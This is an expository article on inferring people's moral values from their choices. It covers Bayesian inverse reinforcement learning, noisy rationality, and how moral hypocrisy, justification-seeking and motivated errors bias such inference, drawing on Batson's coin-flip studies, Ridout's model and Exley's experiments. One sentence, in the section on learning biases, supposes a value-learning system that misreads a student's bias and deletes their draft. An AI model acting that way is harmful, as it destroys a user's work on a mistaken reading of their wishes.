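# Moral hypocrisy, licensing and self-serving bias as error models for inferring moral values

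## How values are inferred from conduct, and why errors matter

Value inference means estimating what people value from what they do or say. Economists use it to predict how a tax will change what people buy, and AI researchers use it so that a system can serve goals nobody has written down. Moral values are harder to infer. Suppose Marta can take $8 and leave a stranger with nothing, or take $5 and give the stranger $5. When the screen shows both people's payoffs, she splits the money. When the stranger's payoff is hidden but she can reveal it for free by pressing a button, she doesn't press it and takes the $8. She may care about strangers but fail to think of them when nothing reminds her. Or she may care mostly about not looking selfish, and not knowing the stranger's payoff gives her an excuse. Her choices fit both explanations, but a system that gave away money on her behalf would act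 very differently depending on which one it adopted.

### From choices back to values

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for this kind of inference. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a numerical description of how much an agent values each outcome or action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning searches instead for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000, but econometricians had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s, as Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Route choice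 is an easy case, though, because few people choose a route to appear moral.

A reward function predicts nothing until something turns it into action. That something is the planner: the process, with all its biases, that leads from a person's values to the person's choices. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, define it as a map that takes a reward function and returns the probability of each action in each situation, and they note that researchers assume the type of planner before the inference starts. An error model is an explicit assumption about how choices depart from what the person's values would recommend. With these pieces in place, the inference is an application of Bayes' rule:

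P(values | choices) ∝ P(choices | values, planner) × P(values)

Here P(values) is how plausible each set of values seemed before anyone observed the person's choices, and P(choices | values, planner) is how likely those choices would be if the person held those values and acted through that planner. Multiplying the two for every candidate set of values, then rescaling the results to add up to one, gives a probability for each set. The planner appears only once in the formula, but in Marta's case the answer depends entirely on it.

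Most work uses the planner of noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

Better options get a higher probability, and β sets how much higher. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at high β the person almost always picks the best option. Suppose Marta values an outcome at her own dollars plus w times the stranger's dollars. Here w is her moral weight, the value she puts on another's benefit relative to her own. If w is 0.8, the split is worth 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 to her and keeping the money is worth 8. She then splits with probability e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁸), or about 73 percent, at β = 1 and 95 percent at β = 3. If w is only 0.4, the split is worth 7, and at β = 1 she chooses it 27 percent of the time. An observer who assumed β = 1, gave the two weights even odds and then saw her split the money once would favour 0.8 by 2.7 to 1.

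Researchers interpret the noise in the formula differently. According to Rawat and Rust, econometricians usually attribute it to circumstances that the person sees and the researcher does not, so a choice that looks odd may not be a mistake. The early Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning treated the same noise as a failure to optimise. Researchers from the two fields can fit the same equations to the same data and still disagree about whether anyone made a mistake.

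### When the mistakes lean one way

Random mistakes do little harm to the inference. If Marta's weight is 0.8 and she makes a hundred fully informed choices, about 27 will be lapses. A learner with β = 1 predicts about that many for a weight of 0.8, so it infers the right weight.

Now suppose that her weight is still 0.8 but that she forgets the stranger whenever the payoff is out of sight. The learner watches twenty choices, five with the payoff on the screen and fifteen with the button, and treats all twenty as informed. It sees five splits and fifteen refusals. Each refusal multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by 2.7 and each split divides them by 2.7, so the surplus of ten refusals leaves odds of about 22,000 to 1 for 0.4. More of the same data would only make the learner more confident in the wrong weight. If her weight is really 0.4 but she splits for show, fifteen choices with the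 payoff on the screen and five with the button produce the opposite error, with odds of about 22,000 to 1 for 0.8. In both cases the inferred weight depends on the mix of situations that the learner happened to see.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports, in its review of earlier theory, that noisy rationality, which treats errors as random, identifies the best course of action with enough data only for people who take the best action more often than any other. Marta with her button does not meet that condition. Noisy rationality is still a better default than perfect rationality. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), perfect rationality tolerates no misdescription of the person, while noisy rationality tolerates several kinds. Those kinds do not include a consistent bias strong enough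 to make the worse act the usual one.

The learner could correct for the bias by building it into the planner, but the result depends on which bias it builds in. Suppose it sees ten choices, five splits with the payoff on the screen and five refusals with the button, and starts from even odds. One possible planner leaves out the stranger's payoff whenever it is off the screen. Marta would then take the $8 about 95 percent of the time whatever her moral weight, so only the splits would give evidence about that weight. In another planner, she guesses the missing payoff correctly, and splitting earns an image bonus worth $2 whenever a refusal would plainly look selfish. With β = 1 throughout, the odds are as follows.

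| Error model | Odds after the same ten choices |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes only | Even between 0.4 and 0.8 |
| Stranger's payoff drops out when off the screen | About 150 to 1 for 0.8 |
| Splitting earns an image bonus when the payoff shows | About 40 to 1 for 0.4 |

The figures are invented, but the problem is general. A proof shows that behaviour alone is not enough to separate values from errors. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), using the wrong error model damaged inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

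A learner must also know which bias is at work. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several nights of little sleep. The student underestimated the work. A learner that assumes noise cannot tell whether the student did this or overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. A learner that assumes the wrong bias, an excessive taste for immediate reward, may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues add that such a system might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

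### Inconsistent agents, then and now

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) is the best-known early attempt to build systematic error into value inference. Its motivating example is a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model might predict this person's conduct very well and still get their values wrong. The paper therefore allows the planner to have false beliefs and to discount the future inconsistently. A reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k is the strength of the discounting, so a nearby temptation can outweigh a better option further off. Some of the simulated agents foresee this and take a detour, while others don't and give in on the way. The method infers values, beliefs, discounting and noise together.

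In the paper's demonstration, an agent eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model with noise as its only source of error infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as an accident. The model with inconsistent discounting gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, because the agent took a longer route that is best explained as an effort to avoid temptation. Fifty human judges saw the same three episodes, and 54 percent also judged that the agent prefers the café. With a margin of error of seven points, that result is hard to distinguish from chance, so the human comparison gives the model only weak support. The paper's lasting contribution is the principle that the option a person chooses most often may not be the one they value most.

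The smoker also feels regret, whereas Marta may feel none. Evans and colleagues can call the cigarettes an error because the smoker agrees that they are.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) write in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that many combinations of reward function and planner generate the same behaviour, so any inference about rewards needs an assumption about how people plan. They replaced the usual assumption of unlimited foresight with foresight that varies from moment to moment. In a simulated road-crossing task with 52 participants, this raised the share of actions the model predicted correctly from 55 to 65 percent. The inferred rewards stayed consistent with those of the standard method, so the improvement came from a better model of planning rather than a new view of what people wanted. This is a reason not to judge error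 models by predictive accuracy alone.

Other researchers try to infer the bias itself. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulate drivers who overlook ice on the road. Such a driver crosses the ice and risks sliding into a parked car, and an observer who assumes full attention may conclude that the driver hardly minds a crash. Banerjee and colleagues could estimate from the behaviour of 1,000 simulated drivers how strongly each one ignored different objects, though their estimates were worse for the potentially more serious biases, such as ignoring parked cars. Marta's button is a similar case, except that she earns $3 by overlooking the stranger, while the driver who overlooks ice is worse off. When a mistake benefits the person who makes it, an observer has reason to doubt that it is a mistake, and none of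 these planners accounts for that doubt. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on whether poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from irrational beliefs.

### Acts and judgements

A system can learn from people's judgements as well as their acts, by asking them which of two answers, plans or deeds is better. Language models get much of their training this way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws on both acts and judgements, and notes that the rewards systems learn from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular human values or ethical principles.

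Acts and judgements are open to different errors. Sharing costs Marta money, whereas approving of someone else who shares costs her nothing. Her judgements may therefore be fairer than her conduct, or they may favour sharing only because she gives up nothing by approving of it. Judgements also have consistent biases. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) argues that a near-even split of opinion can mean that two options are about equally good, or that the difference is large but hard to notice. Xing also shows that a consistent default, such as a liking for familiar formats, can be learned as part of an option's value. If attention is the same for every comparison, the learned score for an option equals β times its true value plus the default, and the model fits the data perfectly, so the default can't be detected from the fit. A consistent bias towards one's own side would enter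 the learned values undetected in the same way.

A model with a fixed β cannot mark such judgements as suspect. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lowers β for each judgement that a language model flags as probably biased, so that it counts for less. In tests with three biased labels for every sound one, the resulting models chose the unbiased response more often than models trained in the ordinary way. The method is useful, but a judgement with a low β still influences the result in its original direction, only more weakly. The test questions also had a recognisably less biased answer, and there is no such reference answer for how much a stranger's $5 ought to count.

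### The conduct that needs explaining

Much of the evidence about moral conduct comes from the dictator game, an experiment in which one person decides how to divide money with a recipient who cannot refuse or retaliate, so giving has no strategic purpose. In the standard version, where the sum is fixed, generosity and a dislike of inequality still look the same, because every dollar given away both helps the recipient and narrows the gap. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) addressed this problem by varying the payoffs at random across 625 possible games and then fitting a noisy-rationality model to the choices. Most people gave a stranger's payoff some positive weight and their own roughly nine times more. That estimate deliberately leaves out reputation and self-image, but the players met identifiable counterparts over repeated rounds, and a wish to seem generous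 could have raised the estimated weight on the stranger's payoff for some of them.

Moral hypocrisy is seeking to appear moral, to others or to oneself, while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. Moral licensing is acting less morally after doing something moral, as when someone donates to charity in the morning and is mean to people that afternoon. Self-serving bias is judging facts or fairness in one's own favour. For example, two flatmates may each sincerely believe that they do most of the cleaning.

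Researchers explain such conduct in five main ways, and each would give a value-learning system a different planner. One account holds that people want to appear moral while giving up as little as possible, which makes Marta's splits the misleading part of her record. Another holds that people pursue their own interest only as far as they can justify it. Economists often model people as trading material gain against morality and image, so that both her splits and her refusals express real preferences. A more charitable account holds that people have sincere moral standards but misjudge their own case, which makes her refusals the misleading part. Finally, people may treat their good deeds as permission for later lapses, in which case the system can't interpret any single choice without knowing what the person did before it.

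## The view that people want to appear moral at the lowest cost

Daniel Batson, a social psychologist at the University of Kansas, contrasted moral hypocrisy with moral integrity, the wish to actually be fair. An observer can't tell the two motives apart when being fair is the only way to look fair, so Batson built a situation in which people could look fair without being fair. *Moral masquerades* (Batson, 2008) reviewed a decade of results and reported considerable evidence of hypocrisy and little of integrity.

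### The task-assignment experiment

Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, describes the procedure. The experimenter tells a participant that there are two tasks, one for the participant and one for another person, who does not actually exist. One task is easy and earns a ticket for a $30 raffle, while the other is dull and earns nothing. The experimenter explains that the participant will assign the tasks, that the two people will not meet, and that the other person will never know that anyone made this choice. The participant decides alone behind a closed door, and afterwards rates how morally right the decision was on a scale from 1 to 9.

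*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports three small studies of this kind with 80 female undergraduates. In Study 1, which involved no coin and no mention of morality, people showed ordinary selfishness and admitted it. Of 20 participants, 16 gave themselves the better task, and only one said afterwards that this was moral. Sie reports that those who took the better task rated their decision at 4.4 on average, while those who gave it away rated theirs at 8.4.

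Study 2 gave participants a way to look fair. They read that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and they received a coin in a sealed plastic wrapper to use if they wished. Ten of the 20 flipped it, and nine of those ten took the better task. Honest flips would have given the better task to about five of them, and to nine or more only about 1 percent of the time. Participants who did not use the coin took the better task just as often, so the flipping did not help the partner. Yet people who had used the coin and ended up with the better task rated their decision at 7.11, against 3.56 for those who had not used it.

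In Study 3, participants could instead accept the experimenter's task assignment. They accepted it significantly more often when it gave them the better task.

When participants in a later version expected their partner to find out how they had decided, 80 percent used the coin, but participants took the better task as often as before. In another version, where poor performance could bring electric shocks, 30 percent used the coin and everyone took the better task. The result with the informed partner is the strongest evidence for Batson's account, because people who wanted to be fair would have given the better task away more often.

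Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy*, tested two explanations of the pattern that do not involve hypocrisy and found no support for either. One was that people cheated because the social standard of fairness was not on their minds. The other was that flippers rated themselves highly because some of them had really won and had nothing to hide. Honest winners also did not explain why measures of personal moral responsibility failed to predict how people behaved. To tell winners from cheats, the researchers used coloured labels that they could see through a tiny opening in a covered window. Participants who cheated on the flip rated their decision at 5.56, and those who took the better task without flipping rated theirs at 3.89. That gap is less than half the size of the one in 1997, which suggests that honest winners accounted for part of the original difference, though not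 all. The labels also ruled out confusion about which side of the coin meant what. In an earlier paper, also called *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), labels had not made the results any fairer, but a mirror had.

### How many losers overrode the coin

Nobody watched the ten flippers of 1997, but simple arithmetic gives a minimum for the cheating. Suppose that 90 percent of flippers take the better task. A fair coin gives it to 50 percent, so the other 40 percent must have lost and taken it anyway. Only 50 percent lost in the first place, so at least 40 out of every 50 losers, or 80 percent, overrode the coin. More generally, if s is the share of flippers who end up with the better task and r is the share of losers who override the result, then

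r ≥ 2s − 1

This is a minimum because it assumes that every winner kept the better task. If some winners gave it away, more losers must have cheated to produce the same total.

With only ten people, nine out of ten is compatible with anywhere from about one in ten to nearly all of those who lost the coin flip ignoring it. Other studies have larger samples. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, ran three online versions with 1,151 people, who each decided whether they or a partner would do twenty minutes of arithmetic while the other did five. Defever (2016), in *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, used Batson's materials with 161 students at Michigan State University and filmed them.

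| Experiment | Took the better task after using the coin or randomiser | Minimum share of losers who overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Batson, 1997, Study 2 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 80% |
| Dong and colleagues, own coin | 69 of 101 (68%) | 37% |
| Dong and colleagues, computer randomiser | 205 of 233 (88%) | 76% |
| Dong and colleagues, own coin again | 168 of 242 (69%) | 39% |
| Defever, labelled coin | 57 of 81 (70%) | 41% |

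Every row is well above 50 percent, so people do cheat on the flip. But in the three larger samples with a real coin, the minimum share of losers who cheated is about 40 percent, half of Batson's figure. Defever's recordings provide a check on this estimate, since they show 16 people losing the flip and taking the better task anyway. The average ratings imply that about 37 people lost, so roughly 43 percent of losers ignored the result. The other 21 or so accepted the dull task when they could easily have lied.

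In Defever's sample, 63 of the 161 people took the better task without flipping the coin. If the winners would have cheated at the same rate as the losers, the sample contained about 35 hypocrites in Batson's sense, and nearly twice as many people who made no effort to look fair. The evidence that people cheat is also better than the evidence that a faked flip makes them feel moral. Losers who overrode the coin rated their decision at 5.06, and people who took the better task without flipping rated theirs at 4.32, a difference well within chance for groups of this size. Real winners rated theirs at 7.71.

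Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, made cheating visible by rigging a computer draw so that it always gave the participant the dull task. Among Chinese undergraduates in a neutral mood, 12 of the 25 who had chosen the draw ignored its result. Only 3 of 28 did so while holding strings such as "f594jn8" in memory, whereas 20 of 27 did so after a tiring attention task. The groups are small, but the large differences suggest that people's readiness to override a draw varies with their circumstances, so a system could not measure it once and rely on the result. Placing a low weight on morality would not explain why distracted people were fairer. Sun and colleagues suggest that people need spare mental capacity to justify cheating to themselves, which fits Batson's view that full-blown hypocrisy requires self-deception.

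### The error model

Batson's account gives a value-learning system a planner in which each option is worth

own gain + w × partner's gain + b if the procedure looks fair

where the moral weight w is low and b is an image bonus. Suppose the better task is worth $5 more than the dull one to whoever gets it, w is 0.1 and b is $1. Taking the better task openly is worth 5. Flipping the coin and obeying it is worth 3.75 on average: 2.50 for one's own chance, 0.25 for the partner's and 1 for looking fair. Flipping it and ignoring a loss is worth 6. In fact, cheating with the coin comes out best at any positive b, so the model predicts that everybody will flip. About half of the participants in the standard version did not, and for them the system would have to assume a bonus near zero.

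The flip is evidence about the norm, because it shows what Marta expects to look fair. It provides little evidence about w, because she would earn the same bonus whether or not she cared about the partner. The outcome is evidence about Marta herself. If she always obeys the coin, she gets the better task half the time, and if she always cheats, she gets it every time. A system that cannot see the coin should therefore treat one apparent win as only 2 to 1 evidence for cheating, and five in a row as 32 to 1. A single flip that leaves her with the dull task would show that she does not always cheat.

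Dong and colleagues found some experimental support for treating the two separately. When they led people to feel morally superior to others, fewer of them openly took the shorter task, but those who used the randomiser cheated no less.

Even if the system knew that Marta had overridden a loss, it could not conclude that her moral weight is low. The better task is worth the same to both people, so anyone with a weight below 1 would rather have it. At a weight of 0.8, Marta values her partner's $5 at $4, so she still gains $1 by overriding the coin. She will do it unless obeying a fair procedure is worth more than $1 to her. From her cheating, the system can therefore infer an upper limit on how much she values fair procedure, but almost nothing about how much she cares about her partner. If it estimated a weight of 0.1 from these experiments, that number would come from its own assumptions.

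One result from Batson's laboratory fits the model badly. In an unpublished follow-up that Sie describes, participants could let the experimenter flip the coin. With the numbers above, that option is worth 3.75, because nobody can ignore the result, while a private flip is worth 6. Yet 80 percent of those who decided to use the coin let the experimenter flip it. The share fell to 25 percent when poor performance on the dull task meant mild electric shocks, and half of the participants then took the better task without using the coin. Batson and Thompson (2001), in *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, call this overpowered integrity, meaning that people set out to be moral but give up once they see what they would lose. They also argue that someone who drops a principle whenever following it would mean a personal loss has no real principle.

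That seems too harsh. A person who lets someone else flip the coin takes a real risk, because they have an even chance of losing the better task. In that version, the flip is evidence about the person as well as the norm, so a system would have to know who controlled the coin to interpret it. Batson nevertheless wrote in *What's Wrong with Morality?* (2011) that there was very little evidence of integrity, which is hard to reconcile with the 80 percent.

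### Whether participants accept the principle

Sie doubts Batson's assumption that participants who call a coin toss fair accept it as a standard for their own conduct. If two people kneel at the same moment to help a stranger pick up spilled groceries, and both see an expensive bracelet on the ground, tossing a coin for it seems natural. If one of them got there first and saw the bracelet before the other arrived, offering the latecomer an even chance would be kind, but few people would call it a duty. Sie thinks the participant who assigns the tasks is much like the helper who got there first, since the partner is out of sight and will never know. People who call a coin toss the most moral method may be describing an ideal. If so, those who take the better task aren't breaking a rule they live by.

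The ratings from 1997 give this some support. People who took the better task in Study 1 rated their choice 4.4 on average, close to the midpoint of the scale from 1 to 9, so they seem to have thought it unimpressive rather than wrong. The experimenters also supplied the principle in the versions with a coin. In Defever's sample, 56 percent named a coin flip or another even-handed method as the most moral approach, but participants had just read that most people consider such a method the fairest.

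Sie's argument explains open taking much better than it explains cheating. Someone who feels entitled to the better task can just take it, and has no need to flip a coin, lose and take it anyway. Of the 16 people Defever filmed cheating this way, 13 still named an even-handed method, or giving the better task away, as the most moral choice. Sie replies that people care so much about appearing moral that a principle can influence them as soon as someone labels it moral, even if they would not accept it in daily life, and that some then deceive themselves. The norm behind the flip may therefore hold only when an experimenter has just announced it, and a system that inferred that people want to toss a coin for every piece of good luck would be wrong in most situations.

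May (2017), in *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue*, uses the private flip as evidence against Batson. Participants fiddled with the coin even though they believed that nobody would learn how they had decided. May argues that they wanted to be able to justify their choice by their own principles, and that this is a form of moral integrity, mixed with self-interest. Batson could reply that the experimenter was still a possible audience, since an opened wrapper would show that someone had used the coin. He could also say that hypocrites want to appear moral to themselves. But May's argument is stronger, because looking good in one's own eyes matters little to a person who does not care about being good. The image bonus in the error model may therefore be partly a moral value, in which case a system that subtracted all of it as show would discard something the person cares about.

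### The failed replication of the group effect

Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno extended the idea of moral hypocrisy to how people judge one another. As Northeastern University (2007) described their study, participants could assign an easy task and a tedious one at random or as they preferred, and about 88 percent skipped the random procedure and gave themselves the easy task. They judged their own act much more mildly than others judged the same act by a stranger. But people judged a stranger who shared some trivial trait with them as leniently as participants judged themselves, so hypocrisy seemed to cover one's group as well as oneself.

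The original study had 76 participants. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated it online with 610 Americans and then ran a version with 606 Democrats and Republicans. In the direct replication, they had participants estimate the number of dots on a screen, then randomly assigned them to groups called overestimators and underestimators. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* that the researchers left out participants who had volunteered for the harder task. The remaining participants generally thought that members of the other group had assigned the tasks as fairly as the participants themselves and their own group had. Only people who identified strongly with their new group favoured it. In the political version, however, participants judged members of the other party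 as less fair than members of their own.

The failed replication is direct evidence against the claim that people extend their leniency towards themselves to any group they belong to, however trivial. It also weakens the evidence that people judge themselves more mildly than others, because participants in the direct replication did not rate themselves as fairer than the other group. In a later study by Valdesolo and DeSteno, however, participants again rated their own transgressions as fairer than the same acts by other people. Sun and colleagues found a similar gap when 150 students rated imagined misdeeds, though it disappeared in the group that was memorising strings.

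In his coin studies, Batson counted who ended up with the better task, whereas Robertson and colleagues tested how fair people thought such choices were. Someone can override a coin without excusing a teammate who does the same, so the replication doesn't directly test Batson's results. It matters most to a system that learns from people's moral judgements. That system has some reason to correct for party when people judge their political opponents, but no good reason to correct for loyalty to trivial groups in general.

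## The view that people pursue self-interest within what they can justify

May thought that people fiddled with the coin in private because they wanted to be able to justify their choice. Ridout (2020), in *A Model of Justification*, builds a mathematical model of choice on that wish. The person in the model has one stable ranking of outcomes, the true preference, but picks only options that some "good and reasonable" person might rank first. Batson's hypocrites weigh the benefit of looking fair against what they would lose by it, whereas the person in Ridout's model rejects any option that lacks a justification, however attractive it is.

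The rule is

c(A) = argmax(M(A), ≽)

Here A is the menu of options on offer, c(A) is the option the person chooses from it, and ≽ is their true preference. A justification is a complete ranking of the options that, in the person's own opinion, a good and reasonable person could hold. M(A) contains every option in A that comes first under at least one justification, and argmax selects the option in M(A) that ranks highest in the true preference. The person rules out options that don't come first under any justification, then chooses their favourite from the rest.

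### The cinema experiment

Ridout's leading example is an experiment that Melvin Snyder and colleagues published in 1979. Participants chose between two rooms where a film was playing, one with a stranger in a wheelchair and one empty. They typically chose the empty room when the films differed, but not when both rooms showed the same film. Different films gave them a reason for their choice that had nothing to do with the stranger.

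Suppose one person, Marta, makes three such choices. She chooses film 1 alone over film 2 alone, and film 2 alone over film 1 with the stranger. But when she can watch film 1 either alone or with the stranger, she joins the stranger. No stable preference can explain this cycle, because she would choose her favourite option whenever it was available, and she rejects each of the three options once.

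In Ridout's model, Marta's first choice is to watch film 1 alone, her second is to watch film 2 alone, and she least wants to sit with the stranger. She thinks a good person could prefer either film, but that no good person would choose to watch a film alone if they could watch the same film with the stranger.

| Menu | Options she can justify | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Film 1 alone, film 2 alone | Both | Film 1 alone |
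| Film 1 alone, film 1 with the stranger | Film 1 with the stranger | Film 1 with the stranger |
| Film 2 alone, film 1 with the stranger | Both | Film 2 alone |
| All three | Film 2 alone, film 1 with the stranger | Film 2 alone |

Snyder and colleagues offered only pairs, and Ridout added the full menu to show how the model works.

Ridout applies the same reasoning to a hiring experiment that Norton, Vandello and Darley published in 2004. Participants chose between a man and a woman for a traditionally male job. In one version the man had more education and the woman more experience, and in the other this was reversed. Participants favoured the man in both versions and cited whichever qualification he had more of. Their choices in either version alone would look like a view about whether education or experience matters more.

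### Risk as an excuse not to give

People give less to charity when their donation might achieve nothing. This could be ordinary caution, or they could be using the risk as an excuse not to give. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) compared how people respond to the same risk with and without a reason to want an excuse. She recruited 100 Stanford students and first measured how large a donation to the American Red Cross each student valued as much as $10 for themselves. The average was $17.30 among the 57 students in her main analysis, which excluded 42 who would not give up $10 even for a $30 donation and one who gave inconsistent answers.

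The participants then valued lotteries that had some chance of paying a prize and otherwise paid nothing. The prize was either $10 for the participant or the matching donation for the Red Cross. Participants compared each lottery with sure amounts of money, sometimes for the same recipient and sometimes for the other one. They don't need an excuse when both options benefit the same recipient.

In those neutral comparisons, people treated the two kinds of risk almost identically, and a 50 percent risk of nothing cut the value of either lottery by about half. When their own money competed with the donation, the same risk cut the value of the charity lottery by 60 percent and that of their own lottery by only 40 percent. The effect was most striking for the smallest risk, a 5 percent chance of nothing, which lowered the value of a charity lottery by 8 percent when the alternative was a sure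 donation and by 32 percent when the alternative was money for the participant.

Distrust of the charity, or of the experimenter's promise to pay it, can't explain the whole pattern. Participants also took risks with their own $10 more readily when the safe option was a donation, so they treated risk on either side as a reason to keep the money. When Exley replaced the Red Cross with another student, the effect was about the same size. The effect also seems to be stronger in some people than in others. In a separate task, some participants shared when they knew the consequences but avoided finding out when they had the choice, much as Marta did with her button. When their own money was at stake, these participants valued charity lotteries about 21 points lower than their own lotteries, compared with about 9 points for people who shared and chose to find out.

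The 32 percent figure needs some caution because Exley measured the value of a certain donation only in the first set of questions. If participants overstated their generosity there and answered more accurately later, the change would look like a response to the first small risk. But overstatement would make the charity lottery look worse than the participant's own lottery on every measure. With a 5 percent risk, 42 percent of participants ranked the charity lottery lower when they valued both lotteries in money for themselves, but not when they valued both in donations. Those reversals are hard to explain unless participants were using the risk as something like an excuse.

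Marie Claire Villeval and co-authors found that people exploit ambiguity, where the odds themselves are unknown, in the same way and about as much as they exploit risk. The effect was stronger when the cost of a donation was ambiguous than when its benefit was.

### Biased opinions and convenient mistakes

A person's own opinion can also serve as an excuse. In *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020), participants recommended one of two investments to a client and received a commission that depended on their recommendation. Some learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others only after they had evaluated them privately. Those who learned about it first were more likely to give biased advice. The bias persisted when participants had only a minimal justification, but disappeared when the researchers removed every justification.

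Ridout's rule predicts the disappearance, but it doesn't directly predict the effect of timing, since both groups chose between the same two investments. Ridout answers that the rule describes a choice made in isolation. An adviser who has just judged one investment better can't convincingly prefer the other a minute later. Haisley and Weber found something similar in 2010. Their participants kept more for themselves when a stranger's payoff depended on unknown odds, as if they liked ambiguity. Participants who had just been made to choose between known and unknown odds tended not to do this, because most people choose the known odds and then can't use a liking for ambiguity as an excuse.

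Gneezy and colleagues instead favour self-deception as the explanation, because learning about the commission early changed what advisers believed about the investments. If they are right, an adviser may sincerely recommend the worse investment. In either case, a system that learns from people's judgements would benefit from collecting them before people know what they stand to gain.

People can also use mistakes to excuse selfishness. *Motivated Errors* (Exley and Kessler, 2024) reports three sets of experiments in which people could appeal to confusion to justify what they did. The 2022 working-paper version reports results from 5,432 participants. Participants made mistakes when adding numbers if the mistakes helped to justify selfishness, and those mistakes disappeared when the researchers removed the selfish motive. Selfish motives could also increase or reduce two well-known biases: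 correlation neglect, in which people treat overlapping information as independent, and anchoring, in which a starting number pulls their estimate towards it.

These results bear on the driver who overlooks ice and the version of Marta who overlooks a stranger. A model of a planner with a fixed rate of error, or a fixed strength of bias, would predict the same mistakes regardless of who gained from them. A learner could check whether the mistake goes away when the person no longer gains from it. In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024) reproduced all the published results from the original data and code, but essential data on individual participants were missing, so they could not fully test how robust the results are.

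### What choices reveal about wants and excuses

A learner might already know Marta's true preference, for example from watching her choose anonymously or through someone else. Ridout cites an experiment by Hamman and colleagues (2010) in which people made blatantly selfish decisions when an agent carried them out. Knowing her preference, the learner can work out her justifications by elimination. Whenever Marta passes over something she would rather have, none of her justifications can rank that option first in that menu. The rankings that remain form the largest set of justifications that fits her behaviour.

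This works only if her choices pass a test: adding or removing an option that she wants but can't justify must never change what she picks. Ridout illustrates the test with a division of $30. Suppose that Marta divides the money between herself, Ana, who earned more of it than Marta did, and Ben, who earned less. She has three options:

- $12 for herself, $12 for Ana and $6 for Ben
- $10 for herself, $14 for Ana and $6 for Ben
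- $10 each

Marta likes the first division best and the second next best. She can justify choosing the first over the second because it is more equal, and over the third because it rewards Ana's work. But when all three are available, someone who cared about equality would choose the third and someone who cared about performance would choose the second. She therefore can't justify the first, and takes the second. If the first division is then removed, the model predicts that she will still take the second, so a switch to the third, which is equal, would refute it. Adding an option removes an excuse in this example, although adding a second film provided one in the cinema example.

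When a learner is given neither the true preference nor the justifications, inconsistent choices are its best evidence. If a person's three pairwise choices form a cycle, their choice from the full menu reveals the whole true preference. The option they pick from all three is their second favourite, the one that beats it in a pair is their favourite, and the remaining one comes last. In the cinema example, Marta chooses to watch film 2 alone when all three options are available, so watching film 1 alone must be her favourite and sitting with the stranger must come last. Her pairwise choices alone would leave three possible rankings, including one in which she most wants to sit with the stranger but can't justify giving up film 2 to do so.

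The inference is more precise because each justification must be a complete and consistent ranking. An earlier model by Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni lets people rationalise their choices with reasons that need not form such a ranking. Under that model, the same four choices show only that Marta prefers watching film 1 alone to watching film 2 alone, not how she feels about the stranger.

Consistent choices reveal much less. If Marta recognised only one justification, she would follow it everywhere and look exactly like someone who wanted the options it supports. Her true preference would matter only for breaking ties. The learner may therefore be unable to distinguish a person with strict standards and selfish wishes from a person with generous wishes, unless it finds a situation in which the standards loosen.

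Real choices also contain slips, which Ridout's theorems don't allow for. With three options, there are 24 possible combinations of choices from the three pairs and the full menu. A stable preference fits 6 of them, and Ridout's model fits those and 12 more. Someone who picked at random would therefore look like a person with an unjustifiable desire half the time. The model rules out only the 6 combinations in which the person chooses an option from the full menu after rejecting it in both pairs. For example, a shopper might buy either of two encyclopedias if the shop had only one, but buy neither when it has both. A learner should see the same menus many times before it treats a cycle as evidence of an excuse.

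### The error model

To allow for slips, a value-learning system could combine Ridout's rule with noisy rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × true value of a), for options in M(A) only

The system would give options outside M(A) a probability of zero, or a very small one in case it has misjudged what the person can justify. Since M(A) changes with the menu, the size of the error changes too. The system learns little from one refusal to give, because it may come from a low moral weight or from an honest worry about risk. It learns much more by comparing choices from two menus with the same stakes, only one of which offers an excuse.

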